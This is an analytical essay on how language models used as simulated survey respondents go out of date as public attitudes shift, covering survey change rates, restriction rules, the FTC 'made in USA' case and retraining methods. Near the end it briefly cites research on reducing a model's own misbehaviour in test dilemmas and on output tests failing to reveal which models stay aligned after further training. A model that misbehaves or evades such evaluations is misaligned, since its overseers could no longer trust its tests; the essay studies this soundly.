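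| Assumed date of the model's attitudes | Years behind | Expected change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated cutoff | 0.6 | 0.01 | Allowed |
| 4.5 years before the cutoff | 5.1 | 0.09 | Allowed |
| 7 years before the cutoff | 7.6 | 0.13 | Restricted |

The result depends on which of the measured lags is used. These lags are averages that probably overstate the true lag, and they describe a country's values in general, whereas the rule needs a date for one question. Saha and colleagues found that where attitudes had shifted, a model's predictions for the older and newer years were both closer to the same year's survey in 80–87% of cases. Models therefore tend to reflect one period on a given question. But that year was the older one on some questions and the newer one on others, so a date measured on one question may be wrong for the next.

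### Rates of change in long survey series

The rate $r$ has to come from surveys that repeat the same question. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996, when Gallup first asked, to 71% in 2022 and then fell to 65% in 2026. The share who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46% in 2021, the first year of that question, to 38% in 2026. Gallup has also asked since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay at its present level (Gallup, 2026).

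The table converts these results to the 0-to-1 distance and includes Bangladesh for comparison. For the questions on same-sex marriage and changing gender, the distance is the change in the share who approve. For immigration, the distance leaves out people with no opinion.

| Attitude | Period | Distance moved | Distance per year | Time to reach 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army rule, Bangladesh | 1996–2018 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 9 years |
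| Same-sex marriage, US | 1996–2022 | 0.44 | 0.017 | 6 years |
| Same-sex marriage, US | 2022–2026 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 7 years |
| Same-sex marriage, US Republicans | 2022–2026 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 2 years |
| Changing one's gender, US | 2021–2026 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 6 years |
| Level of immigration, US | 1995–2026 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 10 years |
| Level of immigration, US | 2024–2025 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 7 months |

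Most of these rates lie between 0.01 and 0.02 a year, even though the list includes some of the most disputed subjects in American politics. The general public's view of changing gender moved less in five years than its view of immigration did in one, yet someone choosing subjects by how heated the argument is would probably restrict questions about changing gender first.

Support for same-sex marriage also rose at a fairly steady pace, which is the kind of change the rule handles well. Gallup (2025) gives intermediate figures of 42% in 2004 and 61% in 2016. With these included, the rate stays between 0.016 and 0.019 a year in every period up to 2022, including the one in which the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

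Attitudes in one group can change much faster than the national average, so a user who simulates a particular group needs the rate for that group. Republican support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democratic support stayed at 87%. At those rates, the rule would restrict a simulated panel of Republicans after just over two years and would never restrict a panel of Democrats.

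Published figures on prejudice are harder to use. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) analysed the answers of 1.4 million volunteers in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019. Yates (2025) reports in *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* that self-reported bias fell by between 18% (body weight) and 43% (sexuality). These percentages are relative to the original level of bias, so they can be large even when the answers have moved only a short way along the scale.

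*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) uses American data from the same website to report the average preference for straight over gay people on a scale from −3 to +3. The average fell by 86%, from 0.61 in 2007 to 0.08 in 2024. Almost anyone would call this a large social change, but 0.53 points is only about 0.09 of the scale's six-point width, which is below the tolerance of 0.10 even after 18 years. That tolerance is therefore too generous for questions where most people answer near the middle. Users should set it according to how large a difference would change their decision.

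### Reversals and sudden changes

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen since 2022, so anyone who used the earlier trend to correct an old figure would have overestimated it. Adding four years of that trend to the 2022 figure of 71% gives 78% for 2026, 13 points above the actual result. The restriction rule does better here because it uses only the size of the expected change. It would have predicted a change of 7 points over those four years, and support actually fell by 6.

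The reversal was widespread. Ipsos (2025) found that support on several LGBT+ issues had declined since 2021 across 26 countries. Formal forecasts also missed it. Charlesworth had earlier predicted that anti-gay attitudes would reach neutrality between 2025 and 2045. Charlesworth and colleagues then compared forecasts from the 2007–2020 trends with new data from 2.5 million Americans. The forecasts predicted that self-reported anti-gay bias would disappear by the end of 2024, but it rose by 10%. They failed even though an earlier round of forecasts, based on data up to 2015, had correctly predicted the next few years.

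Even so, most of the new monthly averages fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals, which should contain the true value 19 times out of 20. A cautious user could use the outer edge of such an interval in the rule instead of the average expected change, so that the restriction starts earlier.

Sudden events are much harder to handle. In June 2001, 41% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted less immigration. That rose to 58% in a poll that began on 19 October, less than six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The distance between the two polls is 0.12. By the following June, opinion was back within 0.05 of its level before the attacks. No rate of change calculated from the earlier polls would have predicted the jump, and a model restricted because of the jump might have become usable again within a year.

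Opinion on immigration changed even faster recently. The share who wanted less immigration was 41% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Opinion moved a distance of 0.13 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, but ended only 0.06 from where it was in 2023. A model that reproduced the attitudes of 2023 would therefore have been more accurate in 2025 than one that reproduced those of 2024, contrary to the rule's assumption that error grows with age.

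The long-run rate for immigration, 0.010 a year, would allow a model to be ten years out of date. A stricter rule could use the largest short-term change on record. After 2001, it would have restricted immigration questions for any model with attitudes more than about four months old. Developers often release models more than four months after their cutoffs, so this amounts to a permanent ban.

A more practical addition is to suspend use of the model after a major event that bears directly on the question, such as an attack, a war or a court ruling. Someone has to notice the event, but that doesn't require a survey. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, for example, was enough to make GPT-3.5's estimates of American opinion unreliable. Some suspensions would be unnecessary, since many heavily reported events don't change opinion.

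### Whether a recent survey makes the model unnecessary

Users usually need a recent survey to know how quickly an attitude is changing. Without one, they cannot apply a rule against using models where attitudes change quickly. If the survey asked the question they are interested in, they have no reason to ask the model. The rule is therefore useless for any question that Gallup asks every year, because the poll is free to read and more accurate than the model.

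Most questions that people put to simulated respondents are narrower than those in general polls. An employment tribunal can learn from Gallup's polls how many Americans want less immigration, but not whether people find it reasonable for a manager to ask an applicant about their accent. The tribunal could still use repeated general polls to see whether attitudes in the area are changing.

How well this works depends on whether related attitudes move together, and Gallup's results are discouraging. The table compares answers to four immigration questions from its June 2024 and June 2026 polls.

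| Question | Distance moved, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|
| Hiring significantly more border patrol agents | 0.22 |
| Increasing or decreasing immigration | 0.21 |
| Deporting all immigrants living in the country illegally | 0.08 |
| A chance of citizenship for people brought illegally as children | 0.03 |

With samples of about 1,000 people, two polls of an unchanged public would differ by about 0.02 on average, so opinion on the citizenship question barely moved, if at all. Support for hiring more border agents fell from 76% to 49% in the same two years. Restricting the whole subject of immigration would cover both questions, but would be unnecessary for the citizenship question. Someone who used the citizenship question as the warning signal would have missed the change in opinion on border agents.

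Surveys can also be slow to reveal a turning point. Charlesworth and colleagues date the reversal in most self-reported biases to between April and December 2021, but their working paper, which uses data to the end of 2024, appeared in January 2026. They analyse these data only every four or five years. An annual poll is quicker, but with a sampling error of about 0.02, it still takes several years to distinguish a rate of change of 0.015 from zero.

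If there is no series, the user can fall back on how attitudes generally behave. Most of the attitudes that Saha and colleagues compared moved by less than 0.10, so an attitude chosen at random is likely to stay within the tolerance for several years. But people often ask about an attitude because they suspect it has changed.

### The "made in USA" survey

A second objection is that a restriction removes a cheap substitute for surveys in the areas where people need it most. Arbel argues that simulated respondents could have given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a cheap estimate that was more current than its 25-year-old survey on "made in USA" claims.

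The survey was part of a full review that the FTC announced in 1995 to study how consumers understood "made in USA" claims and decide whether to change its legal standard (FTC, 1995). It found that an unqualified claim would deceive roughly 30% of consumers if 70% of the product's costs were in the United States. The resulting 1997 policy allowed unqualified claims only if "all or virtually all" of the product was American.

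When the agency revisited the subject in 2019, it asked whether perceptions had changed and invited outsiders to send recent surveys (*FTC Seeks Input by October 11 on Its Made in USA Claims*, 2019). Only one workshop panelist, an executive from a jewellery company, offered one (FTC, 2020). In that survey, from 2013, 57% of Americans agreed that "Made in America" meant that all parts of a product came from the United States. A third of respondents thought 100% of a product had to originate in a country for it to count as made there.

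Six commenters then asked for new consumer testing before the FTC turned its policy into a binding rule. One trade association argued that changes in the global economy had very likely changed how people understood the claim. The agency declined in its *Made in USA Labeling Rule* (2021), reasoning that nobody had submitted evidence of a change and that the 2013 results were consistent with those from 1995.

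Arbel attributes the lack of a new survey to the agency's budget, but in the published rule the agency said testing was unnecessary. A cheaper method would have helped an agency that saw no need to test only if the result had persuaded it that something had changed. The agency's reasoning was also weak. The two surveys asked different questions, so similar percentages cannot show that opinion stayed the same, and contrary evidence was absent mostly because few people had looked for it.

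This case is difficult for the restriction rule, because the rate of change can't be measured when a question was asked only once. But one can still compare the likely errors of the old survey and a model. Suppose the model has a basic error of 0.15, about what Gong and colleagues found on American political questions, and its attitudes are seven years old. The survey is 25 years old and was accurate when new.

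| Change per year | Error of the 25-year-old survey | Error of the model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.008 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.011 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.017 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Under these assumptions, the old survey is safer if attitudes change by less than about 0.008 a year, and the model is better if they change faster. The objection is therefore partly right, because a model improves most on a very old survey when attitudes have been changing steadily and fairly fast, and those are the attitudes the rule restricts. The model has no such advantage over the 2013 survey, which was only seven years old in 2020, because both are equally out of date and the model also has its basic error.

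An estimate can be better than an old survey and still not be good enough. The FTC's standard depends on whether at least a significant minority of consumers would be misled, and the agency had put a significant minority at around 30%. With an error of 0.15, an estimate of 30% could mean anything from 15% to 45%, and the agency might decide differently at 15% than at 45%.

Arbel also suggests that regulators use simulated respondents to decide whether to commission a full survey. This use is more modest, but it has a weakness when recorded attitudes may be outdated. The web contains many documents that repeat the FTC's standard and its 1995 findings. A model trained on them could reproduce the old result, and the agency would take the match as confirmation that nothing had changed. A large disagreement would be more informative, because it would give the agency a reason to find out which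 source was wrong.

There is still little evidence from human respondents. A Michigan State University survey, described in MSUToday's *MSU study reveals consumer confusion over 'Made in USA' labels* (2025), was only the second peer-reviewed study of what "Made in USA" means to consumers. Respondents thought the label meant that a product was assembled in the United States entirely from American-made parts, though some raw materials might be foreign. This roughly matches the FTC's standard, but the survey had only 131 respondents, most of them white men.

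The stakes rose in March 2026, when President Trump ordered the FTC to prioritize false claims of American origin, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The FTC then brought three cases in an enforcement sweep, still under the "all or virtually all" standard, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Made in USA Sweep Ahead of America's 250th Anniversary* (2026). A survey would cost $65,000, by the federal estimate that Arbel cites, which is a small amount to spend on a rule that applies to every manufacturer in the country.

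### Restrictions already in force

Several rules already limit what people may use AI for, but the main ones depend on the kind of decision or the harm it could cause, not on how fast attitudes are changing.

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, assessing asylum applications and helping judges research facts or apply the law. The Act allows these uses, but providers must manage the risks, document their data and make human oversight possible. Training data must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The Act does not mention the period the data comes from, although a lawyer could argue that outdated attitudes make the data unrepresentative. The European Commission must review the list every year and can add uses that pose a comparable risk of harm.

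Developers' usage policies also restrict use by subject area. OpenAI prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and law without human review, and Anthropic has required a qualified professional to check outputs in similar areas. These policies apply regardless of how stable people's views are, so they might cover questions about overtime pay as well as workplace harassment.

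Limits on election questions come closest to a restriction based on how quickly attitudes change. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections. Opinion moves quickly during a campaign, but Google set the limits out of caution about false information, and they also covered plain facts about candidates.

Official guidance for judges in England and Wales warns that AI tools may provide out-of-date information. It tells judges to verify what they use and recommends against relying on chatbots for legal analysis. The warning is about information in general, and a judge who checks every case and statute could follow it fully and still accept an outdated estimate of what the public finds reasonable.

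These triggers are practical because a developer can recognise a hiring tool from its description, and a judge knows when a task is legal analysis. Neither can tell from a question alone that opinion on it has moved by 0.10, so a restriction based on changing attitudes would need someone to keep a list of how fast opinion is changing on each question and update it as new surveys appear.

### Human review and checks against fresh surveys

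Existing rules often require human review instead of a ban. A reviewer can catch a model that misunderstood the question or gave an absurd answer, but has no special knowledge of public opinion. In 2025, a model could have given a plausible estimate that 55% of people wanted less immigration when the correct figure was 30%, and a reviewer would have recognized the error only after reading the poll. In court, the reviewer would be a judge or lawyer, and Arbel proposes simulated respondents partly because he distrusts legal professionals' intuitions about ordinary people.

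Another option is to restrict the kind of answer instead of the subject. Arbel describes an experiment on a juice labelled "made from natural fruit" that contains artificial flavours. One group of simulated respondents sees only the front label, and another also sees the ingredients. If the model overstates everyone's trust in labels by the same amount, the error cancels out when the regulator compares the groups. A rule could allow comparisons like this and prohibit the use of the model's percentages on their own. The error doesn't cancel out if the change in attitudes affects one group's answers more than the other's, for example if people have learned to distrust the word "natural" in particular.

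The most direct safeguard is a required check against a new survey. Arbel recommends regular validation against surveys or community feedback, and suggests that the FTC compare a model's predictions about consumer confusion with tests of actual advertisements. He doesn't specify how large the check should be or how long it should stay valid, but both follow from how much error is acceptable.

On a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is as large as the tolerance. With 400 people the margin is about 5 points, so to be confident that the model is within 10 points of the public, the regulator should accept only a measured gap of 5 points or less.

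A survey of 400 people answers a question without the model, so checking the model against the survey is useful only if the result applies to other questions. Suppose a regulator wants to test 200 label wordings. It could choose 20 at random, put them to both people and the model, and use the model for the rest if all 20 results agree. The choice needs to be random because someone picking the wordings could favor those the model is likely to get right. Even if the model gets all 20 right, it could be wrong on up to about 14% of the remaining wordings, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the regulator tests 60 wordings and the model gets them all right, that figure falls to about 5%.

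The check becomes outdated as attitudes change. If the model's answer differs from the survey result by 0.06 and the tolerance is 0.10, attitudes can move another 0.04 before the gap may exceed the tolerance. That would take three and a half years at the rate of change in Bangladeshi attitudes to army rule, and 11 months at the recent rate for Republicans on same-sex marriage. A major event should invalidate the check immediately.

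Checking models' answers against surveys also reveals errors that have nothing to do with time, which the restriction rule cannot detect. For example, models did comparatively well on family life, where attitudes had shifted a long way, and often misjudged attitudes that had hardly changed. A rule based only on how fast attitudes change would exclude some of the models' better answers and allow some of their worst.

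### Who loses access

A strict ban does the least harm to people who can pay for an alternative. Arbel cites industry estimates that a mock trial costs about $10,000 to $60,000. If a court excluded simulated respondents for every question on which attitudes were changing, a large landlord could still pay for evidence of what people think, but a tenant disputing a repair bill would have to rely on the judge's intuition.

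A judge's intuition may be outdated too. If a judge formed a view of acceptable workplace behaviour in 1990, nobody labels that view with a cutoff date or compares the judge's estimates with a survey. Banning the model improves the decision only if the model's estimate is further from present attitudes than the judge's, and on fast-changing subjects both could be far off.

Disputes over harassment and discrimination often depend on norms that have changed, so a ban would take an inexpensive source of evidence from people who bring such claims. But a model that reproduced older norms would hurt them more than anyone, especially if the other side presented its answer as public opinion. Arbel thinks the case for consulting real people is strongest where the stakes are high or a decision deeply affects a minority group. Requiring a check against real people's views fits that position better than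 a ban, provided the party relying on the model pays for the check. A landlord who brings a simulated panel to court would then need a survey to support it, but a tenant could still use a simulated panel privately to decide whether to pursue a case.

Developers could enforce a restriction more widely by training models to refuse such questions, but the models would then refuse students writing essays on how attitudes to marriage have changed, as well as courts. Anyone with a freely downloadable model could also get around the restriction. Courts and agencies are better placed to apply it, because they know how the answer will be used and can refuse to accept it as evidence without stopping anyone from asking.

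## Retraining and fine-tuning for current norms

Arbel's third safeguard is to retrain or fine-tune the model to fit contemporary norms. Unlike a cutoff tag or a domain restriction, this changes the model itself. Arbel doesn't name a particular method, and developers have several, which alter different things.

| Method | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | All parameters, from scratch | A full text collection and the largest computing budget |
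| Continued pretraining | Existing parameters | A supply of recent, dated text |
| Fine-tuning to a target year | Which period's knowledge the model uses | Questions with the answers that were right in that year |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Estimates of what people think | Survey results for many questions |
| New post-training data | The model's own verdicts and manner | Example replies and raters' preferences |
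| Polls or web search in the prompt | Nothing in the model | A recent poll on the question or a related one |

A new pretraining run is the most thorough method, but it does not guarantee that the model will reflect current attitudes, because new web crawls still collect old pages. Cheaper methods often freeze the original parameters and train a small number of added ones, called an adapter. A developer can make several adapters for one model and switch between them.

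### Continued training on recent text

Weidinger and colleagues' claim that models become outdated is based on experiments in *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), which also tested a remedy. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one model on articles published up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both models on predicting other articles from 2018 and 2019. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 16% higher on a second and 8% higher on scientific abstracts. The gap was wider for more recent articles.

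The researchers then kept training the older model on new articles in the order they appeared. On the first news collection, this cut perplexity by 40% for words that had recently become common, but by only 1% for the text as a whole. The older model had predicted terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter" poorly, so continued training may help a model use such words, whether or not it changes the model's judgments about harassment or policing.

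In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) looked more directly for attitudes in recent text. They collected 13.6 million tweets from 21,576 British users and trained a separate adapter for Llama 3 8B on each of 35 weeks, from November 2019 to June 2020. They asked each week's version a question about mood that the polling company YouGov asks every week. For several of YouGov's twelve moods, the model's estimates closely tracked the survey results as the pandemic began. The researchers also asked opinion questions, such as whether Boris Johnson was doing well as prime minister.

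This method can use text written long before the next survey appears. But correlations do not show whether the estimated levels are right, and Twitter users are not representative of the British public. Moods changed sharply in March 2020, whereas opinion on most social questions takes years to move by a few points, so weekly changes in opinion would be much harder to detect.

### Fine-tuning to a particular period

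A model may contain newer knowledge but fail to use it. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested this with 20,148 factual questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's LLaMA 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fitted the facts of 2019 best.

The researchers tried two corrections. One was a prompt that named the target year and gave five example questions with that year's answers. The other was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with that year's answers, after which the model received undated questions. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

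| LLaMA 2 70B | Score on 2021 answers | Score on 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompted for that year | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuned to that year | 29.2 | 27.9 |

Fine-tuning beat prompting by 3.3 points for 2021 but by only half a point for 2022. It seems to have worked by bringing out facts the model had already learned. The training questions were those on which the model's own attempts had come closest to the right answer, and in a smaller version of LLaMA 2 this selection worked slightly better than using all the questions. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not make the model more current.

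The same approach may not work for attitudes. A prompt with the year and a few examples raised LLaMA 2's factual score by 10 points for 2022, but naming a recent year barely improved models' estimates of public opinion. Thousands of pages name a country's new president, but few give the share of people who think army rule is a bad idea, so fine-tuning may have little recent knowledge to bring out.

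Fine-tuning can also change a model's style without changing everything else that reveals its period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried to make models write like authors of 1905–1914. When they asked GPT-4o to continue a passage from the period in the same style, a program that estimates the date of a text placed most of the results around the twenty-first century. After they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages, the program's date estimates for its output were almost the same as for real passages.

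Human experts were harder to fool. For a second experiment, Underwood and colleagues picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as the disease beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus. Some passages described non-European places and tended to include racial generalisations. For each question, the experts had to pick the answer from the period out of four options. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two models without fine-tuning the remaining 14%.

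The experts might have noticed a wrong fact, a modern attitude or weak prose, so the test does not isolate outlook. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model may need pretraining on period text to represent the period's perspectives reliably. A developer updating a model to the present faces the same risk. A few hundred recent examples might remove every dated word and pass an automatic check, while the model still judges workplace jokes as people did in 2010.

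### Training on survey answers

Surveys record attitudes directly, so they are the most obvious material for correcting a model's estimates of them. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American panel. Each training example gave the model a question and a group, such as people living in the South, along with the share of that group who chose each answer. Training reduced the quantity

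$$D = \sum_{a} p_H(a)\,\ln\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

where $p_H(a)$ is the share of people who chose answer $a$ and $p_\theta(a)$ is the model's prediction. It is zero when the two match. If 60% of people chose an answer and the model predicted 10%, that answer adds 0.6 × ln 6, or about 1.1. The formula therefore penalises a model heavily for missing a popular answer, which discourages it from predicting that everyone in a group agrees.

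The researchers tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions and 133 from the General Social Survey (GSS). The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, along with two reference points.

| Source of the prediction | Pew questions | GSS questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Prompt naming the group | 0.138 | 0.160 |
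| Prompt with five similar survey results added | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning removed 41% of the avoidable error on the Pew questions and half of it on the GSS questions. In a smaller model, it helped about as much for age groups, which were not in the training data, as for groups that were.

This is the largest improvement in opinion estimates from any of the updating experiments, but it does not show that the models became more current. The training surveys were waves 61 to 132 of Pew's panel, and one of the test surveys was wave 26, on firearms, so in that case the model was predicting an earlier survey from later ones. Much of the gain could come from learning how survey answers are usually distributed, which would help with surveys from any year. Suh and colleagues list changing opinions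 over time as an open question.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, came closer to testing change. They used answers from 68,846 Americans to 3,699 GSS questions asked between 1972 and 2021. A frozen language model, Alpaca-7B, turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers. A small added network learns numbers for each respondent and each survey year from the answers, then combines them with the question's numbers to predict whether that person would agree.

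To test the system, the researchers hid all the answers to a question in a given year. In the 1,406 cases where the hidden year was later than any year for which the system had answers to that question, its estimate of the share who agreed was off by an average of 4.9 percentage points. In 1996, the GSS stopped asking about busing children to integrate schools. The system's estimate for 2019 was close to the result of a Gallup poll from 2019.

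The system's training data included the same people's answers to other questions in the hidden year, so these were not forecasts in the usual sense. From someone's 2018 answers on religion, race and politics, it can often infer that person's view of marriage. Scrambling the numbers for the survey year barely reduced its accuracy, while scrambling those for the respondents reduced it a great deal. Where a question had appeared in at least two years, a simple trend line did about as well overall. The system had a small advantage when the nearest available year was three or more years away, with an average error of 4.7 points against 5.4 for the best trend line.

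The system can extend a new survey to questions that its respondents were not asked, if people answered those questions in an earlier year. When a question had no earlier answers, only 17.5% of the system's estimates came within 5 points of the real figure. It also cannot estimate opinion in a year with no survey.

None of the three studies of surveyed opinion or mood trained a model on material up to one date and then tested it on later surveys. Ahnert and colleagues compared tweets with surveys from the same weeks, Suh and colleagues did not separate training and test surveys by date, and Kim and Lee kept other answers from the test year in the training data. A court or regulator would need such a test, because it will always use the model after the date of the last survey the model was trained on.

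### Post-training and the model's own verdicts

Training on surveys improves a model's descriptions of what people think. Its own judgments, such as whether a remark is rude, depend more on post-training. This usually consists of supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then preference training on pairs of replies that raters have compared.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each training stage changes a model's stance. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 saved at intervals during training. They then used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

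Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearing its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and replies, raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Developers usually choose these collections to teach a model to follow instructions, not to give it views on immigration. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so a new model can pick up its stance from an older one.

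Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal to none, which is a little too strong, since one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. In most other cases they report, the shift was 20 points or less. The main reason is that the two replies in each pair usually took the same side and differed in length or tone.

To check this, the researchers made 9,453 pairs of replies, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive reply was always preferred, direct preference optimization, a common training method, raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method, proximal policy optimization, had almost no effect even with these pairs, probably because it penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

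A company that hires new raters every year may see little change in its model's social judgments if the raters only choose between two versions of the same view. This weakens the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that present-day raters keep models in line with recent opinion, although the people who write example replies live in the present too. To train a model on a changed norm, someone has to decide which norm to teach, and the developer needs example replies that apply it or pairs of replies that disagree about it.

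The developer also needs the new norm to carry over to situations the examples don't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports encouraging results from Anthropic's older models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training it on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

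Neither source deals with changing public attitudes. But if norms generalize in a similar way, a thousand examples of which office jokes are now unacceptable might not change the model's judgments about office relationships. Examples that explain why people's views changed might generalize more broadly.

### Recent polls and web search in the prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and supply recent information with each question. This works well when the answer is in the supplied text. Lazaridou and colleagues gave two models news articles from 2009 with questions about them. One model was trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the other on text up to the end of 2009, and they scored exactly the same. An outdated model could similarly report last month's poll if the poll were supplied with the question.

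Web search is less dependable, as Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) found in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*. They compared five national polls with models' predictions of what share of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate. Other researchers had collected these predictions almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

All nine model set-ups that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated how many people viewed her favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, and whether predictions were too high or too low depended on the poll. Versions with web search changed their answers more often but were not consistently more accurate.

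Old training text is unlikely to be the main cause of the error. One of the two most accurate set-ups for Harris was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose knowledge cutoff was September 2021, almost three years before she became the candidate. The other was a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search. The models were predicting the views of people who would vote, while three of the five polls covered all adults. That difference would hardly explain errors of 30 points or more. The study used 2024 models, and most of those that searched the web did so through a simple attached tool, so current models may do better.

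Many questions have no recent poll, only polls on related subjects. Suh and colleagues tested whether related polls help by adding the real results of the five most similar survey questions to the prompt. This made Llama 3 70B's predictions worse, as the table above shows. They suggest that their strict output format may be part of the reason. They also used models without post-training, which follow instructions less well than the versions most people use.

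### Checking whether an update worked

A developer who has updated a model usually runs it on standard tests, many of which are years old. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests work for hate speech, where both words and attitudes change. For example, "gammon" used to mean only ham in Britain but became a political insult. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the pandemic, and some groups have reclaimed words that others used against them.

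The researchers ranked 20 models on four fixed tests and compared the rankings with results on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, scored year by year. Models that ranked higher on a fixed test tended, if anything, to rank slightly lower on the dated posts, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.28. All the 90% intervals include zero, so this sample of 20 models is too small to show a negative relationship. But the intervals all end below 0.24, so a good rank on a fixed test is at best weak evidence that a model handles posts from different years well.

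A second test replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word of the same meaning. For more than 10% of the sentences, six of the 20 models changed their classification from hateful to not hateful or the reverse.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also report that most models scored worse at detecting hateful posts in the later years. The mix of posts changed too, which weakens this as evidence of ageing. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half in 2017 to under a third in 2022. The F1 score they used falls when hateful posts become rarer. A model that caught 78% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 27% of the others in both years would drop from 0.76 to 0.64 for this reason alone. GPT-4o, the best model overall, went from 0.76 to 0.60, so most of its apparent decline may not be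 due to changing language.

Fixed tests have a more basic problem when an update is meant to change a model's judgments. Their answer keys record what annotators found hateful or acceptable when they labeled the test. If people now judge a remark differently, a successfully updated model will lose points for agreeing with them, while an outdated model will still be marked correct.

A better check compares the old and new versions of the model with a survey that was conducted after the newest training material and that the developer has not trained on. The survey should include attitudes that changed in different ways and some that stayed the same. Americans' views on hiring border agents and on citizenship for people brought to the country illegally as children would work, because only the first changed much between 2024 and 2026. An updated model should change its estimate for hiring border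 agents and keep its estimate for citizenship. If it changes both, it has probably learned only that the public has become friendlier to immigration.

Passing the check does not show whether a model will still pass after the next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's outputs cannot distinguish a model that will stay aligned after further training from one that will not, because two models can give the same answers today but change in different ways when trained on the same new examples. Developers therefore have to repeat the checks after each update.

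### The price of an update

Fine-tuning a model can cost far less than pretraining one. Underwood and colleagues paid $29.50 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on about 200 passages. They also pretrained a small model, with 774 million parameters, on 26.5 billion tokens from books from 1880 to 1914. The pretraining took 90 hours on eight processors and would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Llama 3 70B has about 90 times as many parameters as the small model and trained on about 566 times as many tokens. At the same price per calculation, training it would cost around $74 million. Large developers train more efficiently and probably pay well below this, but no developer would start a new pretraining run because opinion on one subject had moved by 10 points.

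A new pretraining run also means repeating post-training, which depends on human work. The costs listed in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) include human-annotated data, lengthy training and tests by outside specialists who try to provoke harmful answers. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of research on updating models, calls it impractical to repeat the whole process when a change in cultural norms requires only a targeted correction.

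The alternative is to train the existing model further while limiting what it forgets. Lazaridou and colleagues found that their continually updated model became worse at predicting older text. *Beyond Static Models* summarises the usual remedy as minimising

$$L = L_{\text{now}} + \lambda R - \gamma M$$

where $L_{\text{now}}$ measures how badly the model fits current preferences, $R$ how far it has moved from its earlier behaviour, and $M$ is an optional term for reusing older preference data. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the last two count. A high $\lambda$ protects the model's earlier safety training, but it also protects the outdated judgments that the developer wants to change. The developer would have to specify which earlier behaviour to keep, and the formula does not do this.

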